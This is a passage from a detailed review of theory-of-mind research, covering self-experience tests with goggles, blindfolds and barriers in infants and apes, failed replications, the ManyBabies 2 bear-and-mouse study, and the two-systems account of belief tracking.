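Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a test of this kind for chimpanzees, drawing on a 1975 study of infants and on suggestions from other researchers. It would work as follows:

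1. Each chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with a red rim and one with a blue rim. One pair is see-through and the other is opaque, but on someone else's face they differ only in rim colour. The chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear them.
2. Someone hides food in one of four containers while one trainer is in the room and another is outside. Both trainers then point to a container, and the chimpanzee learns to follow the one who was present.
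3. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room, one wearing red goggles and the other blue, while the same person hides the food.
4. The chimpanzee chooses which trainer to follow. The experimenter doesn't consistently reward either choice, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer during the test.

The chimpanzee has never seen how people behave in either pair of goggles. If it follows the trainer in the see-through pair, it is presumably relying on what it could see when it wore them.

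Later researchers turned the proposal into a test with two groups. One group tries out an opaque material, and the other tries out a see-through material that looks the same from a distance. Both groups then watch the same film, in which someone appears to use the material that group tried. Nothing in the film can therefore explain a difference between the groups. A rule learned from watching other people should also lead both groups to the same prediction.

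The proposal, now known as the goggles test, drew criticism from the start. Gergely Csibra, who later helped run a version for infants, thought it was too hard because an animal might understand other minds without applying the same concepts to its own experience. He also thought it was too easy, since an animal could pass by understanding a physical relation between eyes and objects, much as people understand which objects a camera can "see". Heyes replied that humans seem to apply the same concepts to themselves and to others. She also made clear that the test was about understanding seeing, not belief.

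Two other commentators, Kamawar and Olson, had already tried the test with children. Many children who passed other theory-of-mind tests failed this one, so a chimpanzee's failure would be weak evidence that it lacks a theory of mind.

### Blindfolds for 18-month-olds

*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-group version that Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks published in 2008. Eighteen-month-olds tried either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that looked the same but was see-through. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object. Infants who had tried the opaque blindfold were less likely to look where she was facing.

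In 2011, Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate, Csibra and two colleagues combined the blindfolds with the 2007 test in which a woman reaches through one of two windows. They tested 36 infants aged about 18 months, half with each kind of blindfold. For five minutes, an experimenter held the cloth between the infant's eyes and toys or pictures, and asked where each one was. The infants then watched a video. In the test trial, a puppet put a toy in the left box, and the woman put on what looked like the same blindfold. The puppet took the toy away, the woman uncovered her eyes, and the windows lit up.

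Infants who had tried the opaque blindfold should have thought she missed the toy's removal, and so expected her to reach into the left box. Those who had tried the trick blindfold should have thought she saw the toy leave and so had no reason to reach into either box. In the opaque group, 14 of the 18 infants looked first at the left window, compared with 6 of 18 in the trick group. With the left window as the target, the average differential looking score (DLS) was 0.39 in the opaque group and −0.31 in the trick group.

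The groups differed significantly on both measures, but part of the difference came from the trick group's tendency to look to the right. The researchers had not predicted this tendency, and it was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. If the trick group had split evenly, the difference in first looks would not have been significant (p = 0.16 on Fisher's exact test).

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, which would be valuable because Southgate and Csibra later failed to reproduce the 2007 result on which the procedure is based. The toy was also only ever in the left box during the test trial, so infants in the opaque group could have succeeded by looking at its last hiding place. But that habit alone would have made both groups look left.

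### Masks and box lids for chimpanzees

In the earliest attempt with chimpanzees, by Vonk and Povinelli, the chimpanzees were no more likely to beg from someone whose bucket had a see-through visor than from someone whose visor was opaque.

Karg and colleagues tested 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with a procedure close to that of the 2008 infant study. On one day, each chimpanzee spent eight minutes finding out that a mask was opaque, and on another, that a similar mask was see-through. An experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards one of two cameras with a toy hanging below it. The chimpanzees looked at the correct camera in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had tried. They may follow a turning head almost automatically, since doing so takes little effort.

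The team then used a competitive game in which the experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee, with food in a box on either side of her. If she saw a hand reach into a box, she pulled the food away. In the main condition, one box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid made of fly screen. The chimpanzee could see through the screen when the lids were open. Once they were closed, both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen from hers.

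Eighteen chimpanzees learned the game and took the test. They reached into the opaque box about 56% of the time, significantly more than half. They showed no such preference when the experimenter left the room. They also didn't improve over the session, so they probably weren't learning from which box led to a reward.

The effect is small, at 13 or 14 correct choices out of 24. The chimpanzees did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent, so they may have struggled with the game itself, not just with remembering what the screen was like. In the control trials, with the experimenter out of the room, they chose between an opaque and a transparent lid, so nobody tested whether they would avoid the screen even without a competitor.

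### A barrier in the King Kong film

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues added a barrier to the film with the stone and two boxes. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. An experimenter wheeled in a frame covered with white cloth and moved food and other objects behind it for about five minutes. For 23 of the apes the cloth was opaque, and for the other 24 it was a mesh that they could see through at close range. From a distance, the two barriers looked the same.

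The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same film. The man sees King Kong put the stone under one box. The man then hurries behind a barrier, with his legs still showing. King Kong moves the stone to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that has tried the opaque barrier should think he believes the stone is still under the first box (the target), while an ape that has tried the see-through barrier should think he knows the stone is gone.

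The film follows FB2, which Kano and colleagues chose because researchers had found it harder to replicate with people. Unlike the infants' video, the film also controls for a habit of looking at the last hiding place.

The groups of apes differed in their differential looking scores but not in their first looks. The table gives the p values for the two blindfold or barrier tests that used false beliefs.

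| Comparison | Infants with blindfolds | Apes with barriers |
|---|---|---|
| First looks, opaque group against see-through group | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| DLS, opaque group against see-through group | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| DLS, opaque group against chance | 0.03 | 0.019 |
| DLS, see-through group against chance | 0.15 | 0.42 |

### Why the choice of measure matters

The conclusion about apes depends entirely on the DLS. Kano and colleagues argue that this measure has given more consistent results than first looks in other studies, and that a six-second window gives the apes more time to form an expectation.

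These reasons are plausible, and the DLS results also match those of the earlier ape study. The average score was 0.65 in the FB2 version of the original box film, and the opaque group in the new study still scored 0.52 when the researchers left out apes that had already seen that version. But this match only shows that apes look longer at the target when the man is mistaken, not that they use their own experience to decide whether he is.

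That conclusion depends on the comparison between the groups, where the evidence is weaker. A common correction for using two measures halves the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the difference in DLS (p = 0.033) does not meet it. The comparison also includes only 30 of the 47 apes, because 10 in the opaque group and 7 in the see-through group looked at neither box.

The researchers also changed their plans during the study. The apes at Kumamoto, Japan, first saw black barriers, and the researchers considered testing each ape with both black and white ones. But one chimpanzee was afraid of the black barrier, and the black mesh was harder to see through. The researchers therefore switched to white barriers and analysed only the trials that used them, although this was the Kumamoto apes' second test. They found no significant difference between the Kumamoto apes and the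 others. The changes were reasonable, but they are another reason to repeat the study with the procedure and main measure fixed in advance. Most of the apes had also taken part in the 2016 study.

### Did one group pay less attention?

Heyes welcomed the blindfold experiment with infants but suggested an explanation that does not involve the woman's belief. Infants who had tried the opaque blindfold may have found it more distracting when it reappeared in the video. If they missed the toy's removal, they would have looked left because they themselves thought the toy was still there. Infants in the trick group would have been less distracted and so would have noticed that the toy was gone.

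She had two further concerns. The blindfolds were made of sheer and opaque fabrics like those in most homes, and the experimenter sometimes held them at a distance. Infants might therefore have noticed the difference between the fabrics and remembered how people behave around them. The experimenter might also have behaved differently with the two kinds of blindfold.

Kano and colleagues designed the ape study with these objections in mind. They used unfamiliar cloth, and at each site the same experimenter performed the same actions with both barriers. Eye tracking showed that the groups looked for similar amounts of time at the barrier and at the stone's movements. This makes distraction a less likely explanation here than in the infant study, although equal looking doesn't guarantee equal memory. An ape would look at the target by mistake only if it forgot both the stone's removal and its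 earlier move to the other box.

### Seeing, or just a clear line of sight?

Researchers can't use better controls to answer the objection that Csibra raised in 1998 and Lurz later developed. An ape that tries the mesh barrier might learn only that the mesh does not block the line between a pair of eyes and an object. It could then apply a slightly longer rule, that agents search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. The ape would use its own experience to learn about the barrier without attributing any experience to the man.

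The longer rule still concedes a lot, because the original rule can't by itself explain why the two groups' looking differed when they saw the man do exactly the same things. Meltzoff and Brooks argue that even on this interpretation, subjects learn how a material affects them and apply that knowledge to someone else.

Karg and colleagues make a stronger claim for their box experiment. The closed screen looked opaque to the chimpanzee, so it may have had to imagine the screen from the experimenter's side to work out that she could see through it. In children, understanding that an object looks different to someone else is closely correlated with passing false-belief tests. But the chimpanzee could also have just remembered that this kind of screen doesn't block the view.

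A mirror can separate seeing from a direct line of sight, because someone can see an object in it without facing the object. In 2018, Lurz, Krachun and colleagues found that chimpanzees gestured to humans in mirrors. Kano and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation, although it comes from a different kind of task.

A subject might fully understand seeing without understanding belief. It could use its own experience to work out that the woman in the blindfold saw nothing, and then expect her to search where she last saw the toy. Senju's team acknowledged that their experiment could not show whether infants also attributed a belief to her. For apes, Kano and colleagues recommend testing false beliefs about what an object is rather than where it is, as Scott and Baillargeon did with infants, using toy penguins.

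## The replication record and the ManyBabies 2 study

By 2018, many laboratories had tried to repeat the early gaze experiments. In *Implicit Theory of Mind*, Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) collected 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. They classed each as a success, a partial success or a failure, depending on whether it reproduced all, some or none of the original main effects. Failures and partial successes outnumbered successes for every method, according to *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults*, in which Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues set out their plan for a much larger test.

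A count like this is crude because it gives a study of 20 children the same weight as one of 460 and ignores effect sizes. A meta-analysis can account for both. In 2019, Pamela Barone and two colleagues pooled 56 false-belief conditions with 1,469 infants under two, or about 26 infants per condition. They included looking-time studies, anticipatory-looking studies and interactive tasks, in which the child helps or responds to an adult. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues later noted in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022) that most of the positive evidence came from the violation-of-expectation method.

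But few independent laboratories had contributed to that evidence. Of 15 publications that used the method to study false belief, 11 came from Baillargeon and her former students, according to a count in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* Many studies with null results had also gone unpublished for years, so the positive average is weaker evidence than the number of infants suggests.

### Do different tests agree about the same child?

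If looking times, anticipatory looks and helping all reveal an understanding of belief, a child who does well on one measure should tend to do well on the others. Scores on different spoken false-belief tests do correlate in this way. In *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind* (2018), Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski tested whether four nonverbal measures also correlate, using 66 two-year-olds from Hamburg.

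The children first watched the original videos from the 2007 anticipation study, including FB1 and FB2. They then played a game in which they had to work out which toy an adult was asking for. Finally, they watched a new film in which an agent searched in a place that either matched his belief or didn't. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each ending and how much their pupils widened. In the game and the new film, about half the children saw someone with a false belief and the rest saw someone with a true one.

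Neither the anticipatory looks nor the game reproduced the earlier findings. Looking times and pupils did respond to endings that didn't fit the agent's belief, but this depended on which ending the child saw first. The four measures were not systematically correlated.

The missing correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they reflect the same ability. Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same children, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two gaze measures each had a reliability of 0.3, their correlation would be at most about 0.3. Only 26 children in each condition of the new film provided usable data, and with that many a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. The measures might therefore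 have a common basis that the study couldn't detect. But if they are that noisy, one child's score is poor evidence of whether that child understands belief.

An earlier study, published by Claudia Thoermer and colleagues in 2012, found that toddlers' anticipatory looks predicted their later answers to spoken false-belief questions, but only in stories where an object changes places, as it had in the gaze test. Dörrenberg and colleagues point out that this link could come from an early understanding of belief or just from the similarity of the tasks.

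Barone and colleagues obtained better agreement in 2022, using a task that Wendy Garnham and Josef Perner devised in 2001. Eighty-one children aged about three or four met a bear puppet who lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box. When the bear called out that she was coming, the child had to hold a sieve under the correct slide to catch her. In the true-belief condition, the bear saw someone put food in one box and move it to the other. In the false-belief condition, she missed the move. The researchers added an ignorance condition, in which she saw neither the placement nor the move.

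| The bear's epistemic state | Children who looked first at the side with the food | Average DLS, with the food's side as the target |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 77% | 0.33 |
| False belief | 43% | −0.06 |
| Ignorance | 51% | 0.13 |

The children distinguished true from false belief, as in the original study. But if they had understood the bear's mistake, they should have looked mainly at the empty side in the false-belief condition, and their first looks in that condition did not differ from chance. They looked about the same way when the bear was ignorant, and most measures of catching and hesitation did not distinguish false belief from ignorance either. Barone and colleagues suggest that the children followed a simpler rule, expecting people to succeed if they had seen an event and to fail if they hadn't.

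This was a fair test of that rule, although the experimenter may have encouraged the children to use it. She asked children in both the false-belief and ignorance conditions whether the bear had seen the food move, and corrected those who got this wrong. The looking scores are also less clear than the first looks, because the ignorance score did not differ reliably from the true-belief score. The spontaneous measures correlated with one another, but most were unrelated to the children's answers on a standard spoken test, so agreement between measures is not enough to show that they measure an understanding of belief.

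### The 2018 dispute over failed replications

The commentary by Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate discussed a special issue of the journal *Cognitive Development* on replication studies, many of which had null results. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* was a reply by 15 researchers. Many of them, including Diane Poulin-Dubois and Hannes Rakoczy, had run those replications.

Baillargeon and her co-authors argued that most of the failed looking-time studies had changed the familiarisation trials in ways that kept infants from working out what the agent intended to do. In some, for example, the agent hid her toy in a different box from one trial to the next. They also suspected that infants who did several tasks in a row had confused the tasks.

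The critics replied that some successful studies had made similar changes. In a 2010 experiment by Birgit Träuble and colleagues, the object went back and forth between the hiding places during familiarisation, and the result was still positive. Other changes had made the test stricter. In the original FB-green condition, the reach that fitted the actor's false belief was also the one infants had seen several times before, so researchers had good reason to vary it.

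The two sides also disagreed about the Hamburg data. Dörrenberg's team had shown each ending for a fixed time, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon had ended the trial once the infant looked away for two seconds. Baillargeon and her co-authors reanalysed the first ten seconds and found the looking pattern they expected in the false-belief condition. The critics objected that Baillargeon's team had chosen this period after inspecting the data and had left out the true-belief condition, where only 14 of 26 children looked longer at the unexpected ending. When the critics compared different children on their first trials, as in the original looking-time design, they found no effect in the first ten seconds in either condition.

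A similar argument concerned a helping task that Buttelmann and colleagues published in 2009. An adult struggles to open a box that no longer contains his toy. If he did not see the toy being moved to another box, the child should realise that he wants the toy and fetch it from there. If he saw the move, the child should help him open the first box. Cristina Crivello and Poulin-Dubois failed to reproduce the result, and Baillargeon and her co-authors suggested that the boxes had been so close that children grabbed one on impulse.

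Crivello and Poulin-Dubois first put the boxes on a table because walking to them seemed to put children off, and the original study had lost 54% of its children. When they moved the boxes slightly further away, the success rate rose from 37% to 58%, which was still not above chance. Other laboratories partly reproduced the helping result. Children behaved differently when the adult was mistaken, but did not reliably choose the correct box in each condition. As in Powell and colleagues' helping task, children could behave differently just by noticing that the adult did not know the object had been moved.

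Baillargeon and her co-authors were right that a replication with a changed procedure can fail for reasons unrelated to what infants understand, but researchers can rule out such explanations only if both sides agree on a procedure before they see the data. The critics called for a large collaborative study of this kind. They saw no reason to trust the original findings more than the failed replications just because the original findings came first, though they did not claim that those findings were false.

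### Critics and defenders design one test

Baillargeon, Southgate and Ágnes Kovács, who had published some of the best-known positive results, designed the ManyBabies 2 study with Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy, Perner and other critics. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal *Child Development* reviewed and accepted the plan before the team collected the data.

The ManyBabies 2 team decided to begin with the difference between knowledge and ignorance. In many earlier studies, toddlers hadn't anticipated the actions of even a well-informed agent, so their failure to anticipate those of a mistaken one meant little. Most theories also treat recognising what someone has seen as simpler than recognising what she wrongly believes, and Powell and colleagues had suggested that the more replicable tasks were those that children could pass with the simpler ability. In *A theoretically driven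 meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies*, Phillips also asked whether the replication record might differ between belief and "factive" states such as knowledge, which a person can have only about something true. Yet no anticipatory-looking study had tested whether children's predictions differ for a knowledgeable and an ignorant agent.

The team made a new animated film, which the University of Copenhagen's *Where will the bear go?* describes in everyday language. In the film, a bear chases a mouse, which escapes through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In four familiarisation trials, the bear watches the mouse hide in one of the boxes and then follows it through the tunnel. Before the bear comes out, the viewer has four seconds to look at one exit or the other. The bear then comes out on the mouse's side and knocks on the box, and the mouse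 jumps out.

In a pilot with 65 toddlers and 42 adults, 68% of the toddlers' first looks and 69% of the adults' went to the correct exit. Only 54% of toddlers had looked to the correct side in the 2021 repeat of Southgate's test, so the new film was better at getting them to anticipate. The team removed a small window in the tunnel that briefly showed the animals passing. A second pilot with 12 toddlers gave nearly the same result. Toddlers did not improve after the fourth familiarisation trial, so the team kept four.

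Each participant then saw two test trials, one of each kind:

- **Knowledge:** The bear sees the mouse hide in one box, leaves briefly and comes back. It then watches the mouse move to the other box.
- **Ignorance:** The bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel but turns away behind a door before the mouse comes out. It misses both hiding places and comes back when the mouse is in the second box.

In both cases the bear enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds. The researchers recorded which exit each participant looked at first and how they divided their looking time between the exits. The main analysis used only each participant's first test trial, so seeing one condition couldn't affect the response to the other.

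The ManyBabies 2 researchers predicted that viewers who kept track of what the bear had seen would look more towards the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was than when it didn't. They left open what viewers would expect of an ignorant bear. Viewers might look equally at both exits, expect the bear to choose wrongly, or still be drawn to the mouse's real location. In any of these cases, they should favour the mouse's exit less than in the knowledge condition.

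The mouse changes boxes because the team wanted to reuse the film to test false beliefs. If the bear sees the mouse enter the first box but misses its move to the second, the bear has a false belief instead of being ignorant. The second move makes the later comparison between ignorance and false belief cleaner, but the film harder to follow than a test of ignorance needs to be. The team accepted that a positive result would therefore be easier to interpret than a negative one.

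### Adults tell the difference, toddlers don't

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) reported the results under the same title as the plan. Zimmer, a member of the team, included the full manuscript in her dissertation. The project involved 47 laboratories in 17 countries, according to *Is implicit Theory of Mind a robust cognitive phenomenon?*, a page by the DFG, the project's German funder. After exclusions, the team had data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. They excluded 36% of the toddlers they tested, and the rate was higher in the four laboratories that tested toddlers by webcam (71 of 123) than in the others (217 of 686).

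The team used Bayes factors to compare statistical models. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a model with a difference between conditions means the data are ten times as likely under that model as under one without the difference. The team counted values above 3 as substantial evidence and values above 10 as strong.

Both age groups anticipated the bear in the last familiarisation trial, with Bayes factors above 1,000, but their results differed in the test trials. The percentages below are averages implied by the team's models and refer to the exit on the mouse's side.

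| Group and condition | First looks at the mouse's exit | Looking time at the mouse's exit |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, knowledge | 62% | 58% |
| Adults, ignorance | 40% | 38% |
| Toddlers, knowledge | 57% | 56% |
| Toddlers, ignorance | 69% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted, with Bayes factors above 1,000 on both measures. Toddlers looked mostly at the mouse's exit in both conditions but, contrary to the prediction, looked there more when the bear was ignorant. The Bayes factor for this difference was 21.2 for looking time but only 2.4 for first looks. In simulations run before the study, assuming effect sizes the team considered plausible, the looking-time analysis always gave strong evidence of a difference, while the first-look analysis did so 72% of the time. The study was therefore large enough to detect the predicted effect on looking time.

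The adult result shows that the film can reveal sensitivity to what an agent knows, but not that adults represent ignorance correctly. The ignorant bear had no reason to prefer the empty box, yet adults tended to look there, as if they expected it to make a mistake. In the planned false-belief version, a mistaken bear should also go to the empty box. Adults' looks will therefore show that they attribute a false belief to the bear only if they look there more often for a mistaken bear than for an ignorant one.

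### Why toddlers looked more when the bear was ignorant

The team checked whether data from some toddlers had masked the expected result. Older toddlers did no better than younger ones, and toddlers who had looked mainly at the correct exit in both of the last two familiarisation trials did no better than the rest. The usual practice of excluding children who fail familiarisation would therefore not have produced the predicted result. Toddlers also weren't simply looking back at the exit from the previous trial.

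Schuwerk and colleagues offer several explanations, all of which they thought of after seeing the data. One is that toddlers in the ignorance condition might have forgotten the first box, and so looked more towards the second, because slightly more time passed between the mouse's first hiding and the moment when they had to anticipate the bear. If memory were the problem, however, the older toddlers should have done better.

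Another possibility is that the knowledge condition demanded too much attention. Toddlers had to follow the mouse while noticing when the bear left, came back and watched. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults shifted their gaze between the two animals about 2.5 times on average, compared with about 1.3 times for toddlers. Adults also shifted more often when the bear was watching, which suggests that they were checking what it could see. The toddlers' less frequent shifts fit this explanation, but toddlers who shifted their gaze more often did not anticipate any differently from those who shifted less.

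Toddlers may also have misunderstood the ignorance scene. The bear's back was still visible through the door, so they had to realise that it couldn't see the mouse. Even if they did, it wasn't obvious where an ignorant bear would go. The team suggests blocking the bear's view with a screen or having it fall asleep. Either change might make the ignorance condition clearer, but misunderstanding what the bear could see does not by itself explain why toddlers looked at the mouse's exit less in the knowledge condition.

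Boredom could explain the results in both conditions. By the first test trial, toddlers had already watched the bear follow the mouse four times. The share of their looking time spent on the correct exit had fallen steadily, from roughly 77% in the first familiarisation trial to 62% in the fourth. A continued decline would give about 57% in the next trial, very close to the 56% in the knowledge condition. The ignorance condition may have revived their interest because the bear had never missed the hiding before. On this account, toddlers expected the bear to go to the mouse in both conditions but paid more attention in the ignorance condition. The match between the figures could be a coincidence, but researchers could test the idea by showing fewer familiarisation trials.

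The team also considers an explanation that credits toddlers with much more understanding. The toddlers may have realised that the bear did not know where the mouse was, and looked at the mouse's side because they expected the mouse to reveal its hiding place and keep the game going. This would require them to reason about what the mouse knows about the bear's ignorance. Nothing in the current data supports this explanation, but a film with less friendly animals could test it.

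O'Neill's experiment with the toy on the high shelf suggests that toddlers may understand ignorance even if their anticipatory looks don't show it. But if their looks don't reflect what the bear has seen, a false-belief version of the test would be hard to interpret. Toddlers could fail it for the same reasons they failed the simpler test, and if they passed, researchers would have to explain why they had failed that one.

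### Follow-up studies

*Child Development* does not appear to have published the final paper yet. Zimmer listed it as under review there in June 2025, and Lancaster University's repository still had it as a preprint in February 2026.

The false-belief stage doesn't appear to have begun either. The team considers adults ready for it but wants to understand the toddlers' results first. A follow-up project, MB2P, has started using looking times and pupil size to test whether toddlers react to the bear's choice after they see it. Those measures don't require toddlers to predict anything in time. DFG also describes plans for multi-laboratory studies with children from a wider range of countries and backgrounds.

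## Which explanation fits the whole pattern of results

Nearly all the gaze experiments use the same plot, in which an object moves while someone isn't looking. Their samples are small, and most subjects contribute only one or a few looks. The film of the mouse in the tunnel is one of the few exceptions, with 12 false-belief trials per session.

The experiments differ in method and in the age and species of their subjects, and these differences tend to go together. Researchers have mostly tested infants with looking time, toddlers with anticipatory looking and older children with questions. They measured rhesus macaques' reactions to a completed reach, but tested whether apes would look ahead to one that hadn't happened yet. If 15-month-olds succeed and two-year-olds fail, the cause may be the children's age or the switch from measuring reactions to measuring predictions. Researchers have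 proposed two theories to explain why infants seem to pass a test that three-year-olds fail.

### Early competence and an easier Sally test

According to the early-competence theory, infants already understand that beliefs can be false, and three-year-olds fail the spoken test because of its other demands. Leslie emphasised the need to suppress the marble's real location. But when researchers remove the marble, so that this is no longer needed, young children still usually perform only at chance. Critics saw this as a serious problem for the theory.

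Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, suspected that answering the question was still too demanding, because a child has to interpret it, keep it in mind and choose a response. They tried to make this easier by having children practice during the story. An experimenter read from a picture book about Emma, who finds an apple in one container, moves it to another and goes out to play. Her brother then takes the apple away. Along the way, the child answered two simple questions, "Where is Emma's apple?" and "Where is Emma's ball?", by pointing to one of two pictures. At the end, the child had to point to the container where Emma would look for her apple.

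| What happened to the apple | Practice | Children who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Emma's brother took it away | Two questions, each with two pictures | 25 of 32 |
| Emma's brother took it away | Two questions, each with one picture | 19 of 32 |
| Emma's brother took it away | One question | 19 of 32 |
| Emma's brother moved it to the other container | Two questions, each with two pictures | 7 of 32 |

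The children were about two and a half, well below the usual age of success. As a group, they succeeded only when the apple was gone and they had enough practice, as Setoh and her colleagues had predicted. The evidence that practice matters is weaker than the evidence that the children succeeded, because 25 of 32 answered correctly with enough practice and 19 of 32 without it, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.18 on Fisher's exact test).

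This result replicates, unlike many of the infant results. Beate Sodian's group in Munich found that 74% of 58 German children aged 33 months passed. But only 5% of the same children fully passed another false-belief task that children under three had passed in earlier research, so whatever they understood did not easily transfer between tasks.

Rubio-Fernández and two colleagues suggested that the practice questions train children to point to the last place where the object was. That container was the correct answer in the first three experiments but the wrong one in the fourth, where 25 of the 32 children pointed to it. A child who always points to the last container that held the apple would therefore pass the first three experiments and fail the fourth. The story in those first three has the same weakness as FB1 in the gaze tests, where toddlers can look at the correct window without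 considering what the woman believes.

This explanation accounts less well for the chance results. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age*, describe how Setoh's team answered a similar proposal, that children simply associate Emma with the apple and the container. The team argued that children with such a shortcut should rely on it more when the task is harder, but children given less practice performed at chance.

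In *2.5-year-olds succeed in identity and location elicited-response false-belief tasks*, Scott, Roby and Setoh added a story about a ball that unfolds into a toy bunny. Ava puts the ball in a container and leaves. Her friend finds it, unfolds it and walks off with the bunny just as Ava returns. Ava doesn't know that the bunny is her ball, so she should look for the ball where she left it. The 96 children did equally well with this story and Emma's, but only if the practice questions and the test question began with the same question word, "where" or "which". This supports the idea that understanding the question is part of the difficulty. However, the correct container is again the last one that held the object, so the new story doesn't rule out Rubio-Fernández's explanation.

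Sodian and colleagues then followed the children to the age of 52 months, although only 75 of the original 142 came back, largely because of the pandemic. Those who had passed the easy test at 33 months did better on a question about what someone would expect to find in a sweet tube that really held a toy pig. The correlation was modest (0.28) but remained significant when the researchers controlled for language and inhibition. A habit of pointing to last locations would not obviously help with the sweet tube, so this is some of the best evidence for early competence. The easy test did not reliably predict success on a question about where someone would search (0.18), although that question looks more like the easy test than the sweet tube question does. The researchers suggest that the later search question required more inhibition, but the two correlations are close enough that they may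 not really differ.

Critics also doubt that the other demands of the spoken test explain all the changes before school age. *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words* points out that preschoolers come to understand different mental states in a regular order, even on tasks with matched demands. Children who hear more talk about mental states pass false-belief tests earlier. Both findings suggest that children are learning something about minds, though they may be extending an early understanding rather than acquiring a new one.

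### A fast system with a blind spot

In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009), Apperly and Butterfill propose that people have two systems for tracking other people's minds, because they doubt that a single system could be both fast and flexible enough. Adults need to follow what others are thinking quickly enough to play football, but also to reason about it carefully enough to serve on a jury.

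Apperly and Butterfill base their account on how people deal with numbers. If 14-month-olds see one, two or three things go into a box, they search for about the right number. If they see four, they tend to search only once. Adults show a similar limit of three or four when they have to judge quickly and can't count. Apperly and Butterfill call such a characteristic pattern of errors a signature limit. A signature limit shared by infants, adults and animals suggests that they use the same basic system, which adults keep after learning to count.

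The fast system tracks registrations instead of beliefs. An agent registers an object at a place if that is where she last encountered it, and the observer expects her to act as if it were still there. Sally registers the marble in her basket, so an infant can expect her to go to the basket without representing a belief. The slower system, which represents beliefs, develops at around age four with the help of language and inhibition, and children use it to answer the spoken question.

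Registrations link an agent to an object, regardless of how the object looks to her. *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot* (Low and Watts, 2013) illustrates this with Superman. If Lois Lane registers Superman in the sky, she also registers Clark Kent there, because they are the same man. Someone who tracked only registrations could not understand why she keeps looking for Clark Kent. The theory therefore predicts that the fast system will handle mistakes about where an object is but not about what it is.

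Low and Watts tested this with 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 adults. In the opening trials, a man behind a screen always reached for a blue toy instead of a red one. The test used a toy robot dog that was blue on one side and red on the other:

1. The dog goes from the left box to the right box. The man sees its blue side, while the participant sees its red side.
2. In a recess that only the participant can see into, the dog spins round and shows both sides.
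3. The dog returns to the left box, and the man now sees its red side.

The man should think a red dog is on the left and a blue one is still on the right, so he should reach to the right. But he last encountered the dog as it went left, so a participant who tracks registrations should look left. The participants also saw a version of Southgate's test, in which a woman turned away while a puppet moved a ball.

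In all three age groups, eye movements failed to reflect a false belief only when it was about identity, while spoken answers were more flexible. The adult results are the most interesting because the early-competence account gives no reason to expect this failure in adults, who understand such beliefs.

The result doesn't establish that there are two systems. The dog scene is harder to follow, because participants have to work out which side the man saw on each trip. A behaviour rule that people search for a thing where they last saw it would also produce the correct look for the ball and the wrong one for the dog. Low and Watts accept that the fast system might consist of such rules. The two-system theory also depends on people passing the location test, and in later studies, toddlers and even five-year-olds tended to look the wrong way in FB2, which closely resembles that test. If children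 fail both tests, their failure on the identity test doesn't show that identity is especially difficult.

### Can infants follow a mistake about identity?

Scott and Baillargeon's penguin experiment seems to contradict the two-systems theory, since 18-month-olds reacted to an agent's mistake about which penguin she was looking at. Butterfill and Apperly replied that the infants might have reasoned about kinds of objects. The infants could have expected the agent to look for a two-piece penguin under the other cover, without considering that one object can look like two different ones.

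That reply doesn't work for the toy that a second experimenter turned inside out. Kampis and Kovács used a single toy with two appearances, and 14-month-olds who could follow the trick searched longer when a woman had not seen it. But in 2017, Fizke and colleagues used a helping task and found no such understanding in toddlers. Kampis and Kovács suggest that search length can reveal a slight expectation that a choice between two actions does not detect. The two results could both be right, but the positive one depends on 32 infants selected for passing other trials.

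*False belief attribution in toddlers* (Grazzani, Conte and Datteri, 2026) reports the first use of a test that Butterfill and Apperly designed for this purpose. Fifty toddlers aged 20 to 24 months handled a puppet that was a wolf on one side and a granny on the other, then watched a film. In the film, an actress sees the wolf at one end of a screen and the granny at the other, and the puppet disappears. She then reaches behind the screen and asks where the wolf is. In the true-belief version, she has watched the puppet turn round, so she should know that the wolf has gone. In the false-belief version, she was out of the room when it turned.

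Toddlers who understood this should have been more surprised in the true-belief film and looked longer at the area around her hand. Instead, they looked there for an average of 1.8 seconds in the true-belief film and 2.4 seconds in the false-belief film, though the difference was not significant. The study was too small to settle the question. The researchers wanted a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but with 25 toddlers in each group the chance was only about 40% at the usual threshold, and lower at the stricter one they used. They also didn't test whether the same toddlers could follow a mistake about location, which the two-systems theory predicts they can.

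### Helping someone who is mistaken

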